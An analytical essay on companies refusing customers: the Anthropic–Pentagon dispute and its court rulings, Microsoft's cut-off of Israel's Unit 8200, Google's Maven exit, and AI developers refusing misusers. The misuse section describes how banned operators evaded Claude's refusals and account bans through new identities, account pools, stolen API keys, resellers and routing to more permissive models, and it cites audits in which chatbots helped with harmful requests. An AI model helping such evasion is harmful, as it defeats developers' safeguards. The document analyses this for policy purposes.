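Most of the facts are undisputed. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set them out in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human control.

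Anthropic had only the contract to enforce these two limits. The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, and Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked the model or switch it off. Because Anthropic had handed the model over, it could not act as one of Kraakman's chaperones and had to trust the customer.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

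The mistrust then grew because an Anthropic executive had asked a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's part in a military operation. Officials took the question as a sign that the company might interfere. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic Over Who Controls* (2026) reports that media accounts in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, that January. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

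Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that other vendors had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" and bar it from working with the Pentagon's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Using the Act would have been a harsher state intervention than Britain's help for Huntingdon Life Sciences.

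On 26 February Amodei publicly refused, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

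Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws on 3 March, but negotiations continued. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had called Anthropic an unacceptable risk on 2 March, emailed Amodei new contract wording and wrote that they were "very close here". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days.

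### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because the two laws involved send disputes to different courts. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, refers to "any person" and covers those who sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it.

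On 27 August Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled for Anthropic on the first law. In her court, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public. Her evidence included the threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. The government was also discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model, in sensitive work. She struck down the designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with the company. She stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

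The second designation had stayed in force throughout. In April, MeriTalk reported, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

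Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, he accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law concerns what a supplier does to a product, not why. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that she had criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May.

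That fear has some basis, because nobody can fully predict what a large AI model will do. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its requests. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority relied on such incidents even though Anthropic had resolved them. The majority also relied on the possibility of future updates, although the Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

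The reasoning would be hard to limit to Anthropic, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests and so could be said to manipulate its product. Anthropic made a similar point on 13 October, when it asked the full court to rehear the case. It complained that the ruling "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

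On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing of Anthropic's suit (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably grant one, because it has reversed three major rulings in favor of the executive since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Until then, contractors must keep Claude out of their work for the Pentagon.

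### The cost of the refusal and the cost of the ban

The Pentagon could have kept the old contract and continued using Claude for everything except the two excluded uses. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either. If it changed its mind, it could have hired another vendor for those uses alone. The refusal itself therefore added little to the Pentagon's costs.

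Anthropic's restrictions added some uncertainty. Michael said that Anthropic had offered in December 2025 to consider exceptions, but that the Pentagon would have had to call the company in real time to ask for one. An officer facing a missile attack can't wait for a phone call. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he also complained on television that Anthropic forbade "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. However, RedState lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic allowed.

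Most of the Pentagon's costs came from its own decision to remove Claude from every system. Replacing an AI model on a classified network means testing the new one, getting security approval and rebuilding the software around it. Approval can be slow. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret clearance, although a rival that already held one could start much sooner.

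Staff also lose time while they go back to older methods or learn a new tool. If 20,000 people each lost an hour a week for six months, at $80 an hour, the loss would be about $42 million. These figures are illustrative, but even a loss several times larger would be trivial next to the Pentagon's budget. Disruption during a war could matter far more than the money.

The timetable suggests that Claude was hard to replace quickly. The Pentagon kept using it to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker, even though Trump had written "We don't need it". In June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The 180 days ran out on 1 September, but more than three weeks later the Associated Press (2026) wrote that the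 appeal ruling allowed the Pentagon to "continue to remove" Claude, so the removal was apparently unfinished. By 20 November Michael could say that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". Replacing it had therefore taken between seven and nine months.

The dispute also hurt contractors that had no part in it. Their trade associations told the court about terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons.

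| Who paid | Because Anthropic refused | Because the government banned it |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Another supplier for two uses it said it did not plan | Seven to nine months of removing and replacing Claude |
| Contractors | Little or nothing | Terminated contracts and rebuilt products |
| Anthropic | At most a $200 million contract | Billions of dollars in lost business, by its own estimate |

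*Costs of the refusal and of the ban that followed.*

Anthropic's losses affect whether other companies will refuse, though they are not part of the added cost. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation. The company feared that if the full ban stood, it would lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, at least ten times the value of the contract. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* notes that the losses are the company's own estimate, which no court has confirmed.

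Anthropic could afford to be banned for refusing. It listed on the stock market on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul. A smaller firm might not survive such a ban. Suppose a company with a $200 million contract sees a 10% chance that refusing will also cost it $3 billion in other business. Its expected loss from refusing rises from $200 million to $500 million, so it will refuse only if it cares a great deal about the harm.

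The penalty may therefore affect future refusals more than Anthropic's refusal affected the Pentagon. In September, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation of Supply-Chain* warned that the government could use the same law against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

### What the replacements may be used for

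Under Hegseth's January order, a rival had to accept the "any lawful use" clause to win a Pentagon contract. OpenAI accepted it but claimed to have kept similar limits. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force.

The extracts that OpenAI published were weaker than that on weapons. They barred the military from using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. Within days, after public criticism, OpenAI announced stronger wording to rule out intentional surveillance of Americans. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater", though as the head of a competitor he was not a neutral judge.

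OpenAI may at least find it easier to enforce its limits. It said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety systems, whereas Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude. A supplier may prevent more harm with a modest rule it can monitor than with a stricter one it can't. The work is classified, so outsiders can't check either company's claims.

It is hard to tell whether Anthropic's refusal deterred anything. The Pentagon found other suppliers and denied having planned the uses Anthropic excluded, so there may have been no project to deter. If it did have such plans, the autonomous weapons now face one less obstacle, while OpenAI's contract keeps part of the limit on domestic surveillance. Anthropic's refusal probably contributed to the public pressure that strengthened that contract. Glover thought a replaceable person could still influence others in this way. Employees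 of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, although their employers kept competing for the work.

### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

Microsoft refused a government customer five months before Anthropic did. In August 2025 the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of enormous numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Intelligence sources defended the system, saying it had helped prevent deadly attacks on Israelis.

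Microsoft's terms of service forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company hired outside lawyers to investigate, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting. Microsoft disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry but continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

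The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings, as much as 8,000 terabytes of data, out of a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands soon after the first article appeared, and that it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft announced its decision seven weeks after that article. This gave the agency ample time, since copying 8,000 terabytes takes about a week over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. An Israeli official told reporters that the decision had not damaged the army's capabilities. He had an obvious reason to say so, but the claim is plausible if the data did leave in August.

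A cloud company has less leverage than it should have from supplying something an operator seems to need continuously, because the customer owns the data and can move it to another large provider that sells similar services. Microsoft could have done more damage by freezing the account on the first day, but it would have been acting on a newspaper report and might have cut off a customer that had broken no rule. It couldn't easily check the report itself because its privacy commitments prevent it from reading what customers store, so, like Anthropic, it had set a limit that it couldn't monitor. Smith said that the review had relied on Microsoft's own business records.

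Israel had also protected itself against refusals. In 2021, its government signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with Google and Amazon. The Guardian later reported that the contract bars the two companies from suspending Israeli agencies, even if the agencies break the companies' terms of service. If so, Amazon had given up much of its ability to refuse before anyone asked it to take the recordings.

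### Google and Project Maven

The best-known earlier refusal was Google's. In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the technology. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract when it ended the following year, and promised not to develop AI for weapons.

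Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data-analysis company with no such objections to military work, took over a central part of the project, and Amazon and Microsoft also won contracts. In 2024 the Pentagon awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which had grown from an image-recognition tool into software for managing the battlefield.

Google's refusal may have delayed the project, since its engineers were among the best in the field, but the Pentagon had years to find and train replacements. The project outlasted Google's promise on weapons, which the company dropped in February 2025. Sixteen months later, the Pentagon was testing Google's models, among others, to replace Claude.

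## AI developers that refuse criminals and other private misusers

Most people whom AI developers turn away lack the Pentagon's power. A scammer cannot use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic or frighten its business partners. Even propagandists and police analysts who misuse chatbots for a government usually sign up as private customers, often under false names. When a developer refuses them, they can only try again, look for another provider or give up.

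### Requests, accounts and countries

The smallest refusal is a model declining one request. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic wanted to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused to help, and the propagandist used claims from anonymous sources instead. A refusal like this mainly lowers the quality of the operator's work, because he has to settle for a weaker version or do it himself, and he can try another chatbot within minutes.

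When a developer closes an account, the user loses time and money because he needs a new identity and a new means of payment, and he may lose saved work. He is also more exposed. Anthropic, for example, shares some of what it learns with other developers and with governments, so a user it bans may lose accounts elsewhere.

A developer can also bar a whole country or class of owner in advance. This is a looser kind of refusal, because the developer judges customers by their location or ownership and only indirectly by what they do. People who still want the model have to search for a reseller, pay more, and trust the reseller. Anthropic reported that one group offered cheap access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different, lower-quality model and stole their login details.

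### What users did after a refusal

Developers' misuse reports are the main evidence of what happens after a refusal. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) is one of a series that began in February 2024, and by October 2025 OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, which were only some of its bans. These totals count refusals and are little evidence of their effect, but some of the case studies describe what users did afterwards.

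| User | Refusal | What the user did next |
|---|---|---|
| Platform serving virologists | Claude blocked a request; Anthropic banned the accounts | Returned within days and sent sensitive requests to other models |
| Bird flu researcher | Claude's stronger models blocked the work | Worked with two of the weakest Claude models |
| Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer | Safeguards on Claude Fable spoiled its results | Gave up on Fable; switched to an older Claude model and a rival's best model |
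| Alibaba | Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts | Moved its traffic to a second pool |
| Consultant building a surveillance system in Mali | Anthropic banned the account | Lost Claude's help, but the system ran on local models |
| Probably Russian influence operation | OpenAI banned it | Came back, apparently using other models as well |

*What happened after six refusals. The last case comes from OpenAI and the others from Anthropic.*

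A ban can achieve little against a determined intermediary, as a platform used by virologists shows. In May 2026 Claude blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to find mutations that help the chikungunya virus spread and evade immunity, and to work on them at a military institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not sell Claude. It banned the accounts and alerted the authorities and other AI companies. Within weeks the operator was developing the platform again under new identities, and Claude wrote much of the code that sent biology questions to more permissive models. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm, and such research can also lead to better vaccines.

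Anthropic had more success in the bird flu case. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages about experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals, but only with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help, far less than its best models could have offered. The refusal lowered the project's quality but did not deter the researcher, who carried on.

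Bans cost an operator little if replacement accounts are cheap. By Anthropic's count, Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. If each account cost $5 and lasted a week, replacing them would have cost about $2,500 a day, or less than a tenth of a cent per exchange. If Anthropic had closed each account after an hour, the same traffic would have cost $420,000 a day, or 14 cents per exchange. These prices are invented, but the example shows why banning accounts quickly matters more than banning many of them.

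Other operators pay nothing because they steal access. An *API key* is a code that lets software use a model at the account holder's expense. Anthropic reported that a French-speaking hacker who attacked European political parties ran his campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. Google found a black market in such keys. It also found that most attackers cannot build their own models, according to Security Affairs' *Google*. Xanthorox was advertised as a private AI for criminals but actually ran on commercial and open-source tools. Criminals therefore still depend to some extent on mainstream developers, even when they are not customers.

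Criminals have more trouble stealing access to an AI model before its release, because the developer still controls nearly all access to it. Once many customers use a model, there are thousands of access keys to steal. A Russian-speaking gang attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in the hope of reaching a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes and never reached the model.

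In December 2024 Microsoft went beyond closing accounts and sued a group it calls Storm-2139, which had used stolen customer credentials to reach Microsoft's AI services and resold access to others, some of whom made fake intimate images of celebrities. A court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft said suspected members had begun emailing its lawyers to blame one another. Exposure seems to have troubled them more than losing the accounts.

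### What developers cannot see

A developer usually can't tell whether a banned user has given up or moved to a rival, because it stops seeing him in either case. It can detect only those who come back, so misuse reports record returns much better than deterrence. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it is "only one part of the world of AI".

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on somewhat broader evidence, because Google's subsidiary Mandiant investigates break-ins at other companies and can find traces of AI that attackers obtained elsewhere. But Mandiant sees only the attacks that its clients notice.

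Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic published its most notable and novel ones, which probably involve unusually persistent users. A bored teenager who asks for a computer virus and loses his account may well stop, but developers don't publish case studies about users like him. A developer also has an interest in presenting each ban as a success, so its admission that a user was back within days is more credible.

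After a refusal, a user's later requests sometimes show what they did elsewhere. ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The user later asked it to edit status reports on a much larger set of covert operations. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) adds that the operations' strategy emphasised Chinese open-weight models running on local machines. ChatGPT's refusal was therefore a small obstacle to an organisation that already planned to use other models.

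### The most permissive chatbot

A user refused by one chatbot can try the same request on another. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) tested this with four of the most widely used chatbots between May and June 2026. Google's Gemini supplied harmful content, Claude refused every version of the request, Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation before it began, and ChatGPT fell in between. The researchers also held longer conversations with the four chatbots about the kinds of harm that Canada's online safety law addresses. In about one attempt in three, a chatbot produced harmful content or helped to produce it.

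Refusal was even less common in an earlier test. In late 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys planning school shootings, assassinations and bombings. Eight of ten chatbots would help, while Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Developers update their models often, so neither ranking is likely to hold for long.

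The average refusal rate hardly matters when someone is prepared to try several products, because their chance of getting help depends mainly on the product that refuses least. Suppose two chatbots always refuse a request, a third refuses 70% of the time and a fourth only 5% of the time. The average refusal rate is 69%, but a user who asks each chatbot once has about a 97% chance of getting help. If the third chatbot always refused, the average would rise to 76%, but the user's chance would fall only to 95%. If the fourth refused 95% of the time instead, the user's chance would fall to 34%.

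The average strictness of AI developers matters more for people who do not shop around. An angry boy might ask only the chatbot already on his phone, and a refusal could give him time to calm down. Strict rules at a popular company can therefore prevent some harm even when a permissive rival is available.

The most permissive product may also give worse help. Claude's weaker models were the permissive option for the bird flu researcher, and Anthropic had put its strictest safeguards on its more capable ones. This keeps older models useful to honest scientists, but it also means that misusers can turn to them when the same developer's newer models refuse. Anthropic reported that Zhipu's staff moved from Fable to an older Claude model, and to another American company's best model, because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. The other company's model was presumably not much worse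 than Fable.

### Downloaded models as substitutes

Someone who runs an open-weight model does not need to find a permissive company and can remove the developer's safeguards. Some models have weak safeguards to begin with. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. British and American government testers found that its safeguards did not block attempts to develop software attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

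The leading open-weight models are also much cheaper to run than closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The main disadvantage for an operator who replaces Claude with an open-weight model is therefore lower quality, and the operator may even spend less.

How much quality the operator loses depends on how far downloadable models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that the best downloadable models had lagged by four months on average since January, up from three months in an earlier estimate. The difference was 8 points on the institute's index, which combines many tests, or about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

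Criminals who are refused help with cyberattacks appear to face a longer wait for an open-weight model that can do the same work. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on its own cyber index. The two institutes use different tests, so these figures do not show that the gap has begun to widen again.

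All of these estimates may be too short. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and *How far behind are open models* found that such tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. A four-month gap would then be closer to eight months. Kimi K3 is another reason for some caution. It was the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks at its release, but it performed "significantly below" the newest closed models in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

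The behaviour of banned users also suggests that the gap is real. The two Chinese networks that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 hid their location to use ChatGPT, although capable Chinese models were available to them. One network was producing complaints that American data centres raise electricity bills, a task that hardly requires the best model. OpenAI said that it could not tell why they had chosen an American product. They may have chosen it out of habit, but people who go to that much trouble presumably expect something better.

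When misusers can easily get the same help elsewhere, a developer's own reasons for restraint can weaken, as they do for Glover's scientist. When OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025, it argued partly that another downloadable model already came close to them on biological tasks, so the release would add little danger. That may well have been true, but if each developer compares its release only with the previous one, many small increases in danger can add up to a large one.

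### What a few months are worth

Suppose that every closed developer refused misusers perfectly and that open-weight models stayed L months behind. Each new dangerous ability would then reach misusers L months late. If its misuse would do harm worth h a month, refusal prevents harm of

h × L.

At $10 million a month, a four-month lag is worth $40 million and a seven-month lag $70 million. The gain recurs with every new ability, because the misuser always works with the equivalent of a model from months earlier. In practice some harmful requests get through, as they did on the virologists' platform, so the true gain is smaller.

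Refusal reduces harm as well as delaying it if defenders use the time. In a hypothetical case, a developer gives software companies a closed model that can find a certain class of flaw in widely used software, and the companies repair 20% of the remaining flaws each month. After four months, 41% of the flaws are left for an attacker with an open-weight model, and after seven months, 21%. If the companies repair only 5% a month, 81% remain after four months and 70% after seven. The three extra months therefore roughly halve the number of flaws left for attackers when companies repair them quickly, but reduce it by only about a seventh when they repair them slowly.

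A delay of a few months can also matter if the harm depends on a date, such as an election. For many crimes, however, the lag hardly matters, because old models are good enough. Anthropic reported that a Chinese studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, who chatted with at least 25,000 real users over two weeks in April 2026. A model a year behind the best can also deceive a lonely person. In dangerous biology, laboratory work takes years, so an extra four months adds only about a tenth to a three-year project. The delay is valuable there only if someone uses it to prepare, for example by improving the checks that DNA makers run on their orders, and such preparations may take longer than the lag.

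Refusals can also lengthen the lag itself. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, which is common and legitimate when the other model's owner agrees. Anthropic accuses several Chinese developers of doing this covertly with Claude, and attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. Some of the accused companies publish the leading open-weight models. If Claude's answers improve those models much, refusing one developer also delays everyone who would have downloaded its models, including criminals Anthropic never deals with.

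The size of this effect is unknown. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and those companies might have progressed nearly as fast with their own data. One developer also cannot stop this alone, since Zhipu simply switched to another American model because of Fable's safeguards.

### Barring countries and owners

OpenAI had never officially offered its service in China, but many Chinese developers used it anyway. In June 2024 it told them it would begin blocking their access on 9 July. Within days, its Chinese competitors Baidu and Alibaba were offering free use of their models and help switching, and Zhipu, another Chinese competitor, promised 150 million free *tokens*, the word fragments by which developers measure use. Microsoft said nothing had changed for the Chinese customers who used OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud.

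This substitution was unusually favorable to the customers, who got a discount. An ordinary Chinese software company may have lost some quality for a time, but several suppliers were competing to replace OpenAI. OpenAI's departure also gave those suppliers more customers and experience. Chinese developers were already growing quickly, so nobody can say how much the withdrawal contributed.

In September 2025 Anthropic closed a gap in its country rules that had let Chinese companies use Claude through subsidiaries abroad, for example in Singapore. The new rule barred any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries where Anthropic does not sell, wherever the organisation operates. Anthropic argued that such companies can face legal demands to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. An executive told the Financial Times that the rule would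 cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

Judging by Anthropic's later findings, the rule mainly changed how determined companies bought access. Anthropic alleged that Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, and that MiniMax built a reselling service behind a company with no visible link to it. When customers asked for a Chinese model, Moonshot sometimes passed their requests to Claude without telling them. It did this almost 300,000 times over ten days, so some people whom Anthropic had barred received Claude's answers.

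When an AI developer bars a country, companies that obey foreign suppliers' terms lose access to its services, while those willing to use false accounts are affected much less. A country bar also turns away many people who had no harmful purpose, as did the filters that spam pharmacies used against investigators. It works best against large, cautious businesses that would be embarrassed to be caught, and these are rarely the customers a developer fears most.

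### Checking who rents the chips

If developers cannot reliably keep misusers away from finished models, cloud companies might at least monitor who builds new ones. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed requiring these companies to identify customers who rent very large amounts of computing power, much as banks identify theirs, and to report suspicious projects to the government.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal was based on two presidential orders. President Trump revoked the one on AI in January 2025. The other, a January 2021 order on foreign hackers that he had signed himself, still provides a basis for identity checks, but the department had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025.

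Other attempts have not succeeded either. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have made owners of large computing clusters identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a very powerful model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls on chips to cover their use over the internet, but the bill still needed the Senate's approval.

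Cloud companies have some narrower duties. Sanctions forbid them to serve certain people and organisations. In May 2025 the Commerce Department also warned them that they may need a licence if they know that a customer from China or certain other countries will train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Companies are less likely to know this if they never ask customers what they plan to do.

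These proposals concentrate on training because it needs so much more computing than use. Let N be the number of parameters in a model and D the number of tokens in its training text. As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetical operations, and producing one token afterwards takes about 2 × N. Training therefore uses as much computing as producing

6ND ÷ 2N = 3D

tokens. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 45 trillion. Someone who had the finished model write ten million tokens every day would need more than 12,000 years to use as much.

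Training a model takes far more chips than running it. Training one with 30 billion parameters takes about 2,600 chips for a month, if each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. Few companies can supply that many, and such an order is hard to hide. Once compressed, the finished model fits on one good graphics card. The best open-weight models are much larger, but they can run on one or a few rented servers, and cloud companies routinely fill orders of that size.

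Even a large fraud can require little computing power. The dating studio sent about 2.36 million messages in the names of invented people over two weeks, or roughly two a second. A few chips running a mid-sized open-weight model could probably have generated messages at that rate. A cloud company that looked only for big customers would not have noticed someone renting so few chips. If it examined every customer of that size, it would spend most of its time on students and small businesses.

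An identity check also doesn't stop anyone unless the cloud company has a reason to refuse them. Alibaba and Zhipu are well-known companies that could prove who they are. China has its own cloud companies and makes its own AI chips, although American export controls have limited its supply of the best ones. A strict American rule would make training slower or more expensive for Chinese developers, which could lengthen the open-weight lag by some months, but it could not remove GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 from computers that already have copies.

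## What the law allows, and who gets cut off by mistake

A web host usually has the right to drop a customer it distrusts, even if it has misjudged the customer. But American law has long imposed duties on businesses that the public depends on, and it treats suppliers more severely when they refuse service together than when they refuse it alone.

### The duty to serve

Since the Middle Ages, English courts have required innkeepers, ferrymen and blacksmiths to serve all comers. American courts applied the same duty to railways and other *common carriers*, businesses that offer to carry goods or people for the public. In *Deplatforming* (2023), Sitaraman traced this duty through transport, communications, energy and banking, and found that businesses could always exclude people in limited and justifiable cases. He calls this American tradition "reasonable deplatforming".

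An innkeeper could turn a traveller away if the inn was full or the traveller would not pay. Businesses could also exclude people to prevent harm. In an 1835 case, the judge Joseph Story explained that a steamboat's operator could refuse a suspected thief before he stole anything. By the same reasoning, a web host can refuse a known fraudster's new shop before he uses it to cheat somebody.

Disliking a customer was not a good enough reason to refuse service. In an 1880 case, railway staff had ejected a Black woman from the ladies' carriage and justified it by calling her a notorious courtesan. The judge told the jury that a carrier "has nothing to do with the morals of his passengers" if they behave properly on the journey. But this protection was fragile, and by the end of the century Southern states were ordering railways to segregate their passengers, so the rules on exclusion had come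 to enforce the prejudices of the time.

Courts also distinguished between refusing an activity and banning a person. In the early twentieth century, the Post Office stopped all mail to a businessman named Hoover, whom it accused of running an illegal lottery. A federal court held that the Post Office could refuse his fraudulent letters, but that cutting off all his mail deprived him of property without due process. An AI developer faces a similar choice between declining one request and closing the user's account.

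Most service providers that harmful projects rely on have no general duty to serve. Hosts, payment processors and AI developers write their own terms, and even banks, which Sitaraman compares to utilities, turn people away. He rejects the argument that a company with terms of service cannot be a common carrier, because telegraph and gas companies had terms too. Legislators could therefore impose a duty to serve on cloud companies, but in his view that duty would still allow reasonable refusals.

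### Why refusing together is riskier

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A supplier that decides on its own to refuse a customer has not agreed with anyone, so Section 1 does not apply. Monopolists have less freedom to refuse under other parts of antitrust law. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled against Otter Tail, a power company that had refused to sell or transmit electricity to towns that wanted to run their own utilities.

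A *group boycott* is an agreement among businesses not to deal with someone. One leading case closely resembles a campaign against a harmful project. In the 1930s, members of the Fashion Originators' Guild refused to sell dresses to shops that also sold copies of their designs. The guild said it was fighting piracy, but in 1941 the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal even if the copying was also wrongful. The Court objected to private firms setting up what amounted to their own system of law enforcement.

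In 1985 the US Supreme Court ruled that boycotts should be treated as automatically illegal mainly when the group has market power or exclusive control of something competitors need. For other boycotts, courts weigh the benefits and harms. Providers therefore face the greatest legal risk when they control a service that is hard to replace, which is also when a joint refusal is most likely to block a project.

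Moral motives offer some legal protection. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected a civil-rights boycott of white merchants in Mississippi. But those boycotters were customers seeking equal treatment, and it is unclear how far the ruling would protect banks or software companies that compete with one another.

A suit over coal shows how this uncertainty can discourage cooperation. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, eleven states sued the asset managers BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard in November 2024, alleging that they had used their shares in competing coal companies to make those companies produce less. By August 2025 the suit had thirteen states, and that month a federal judge let most of it proceed. As evidence that the asset managers might have agreed with one another, he cited their "shared moral imperative to combat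 climate change" and the fact that they joined the same climate initiative at about the same time.

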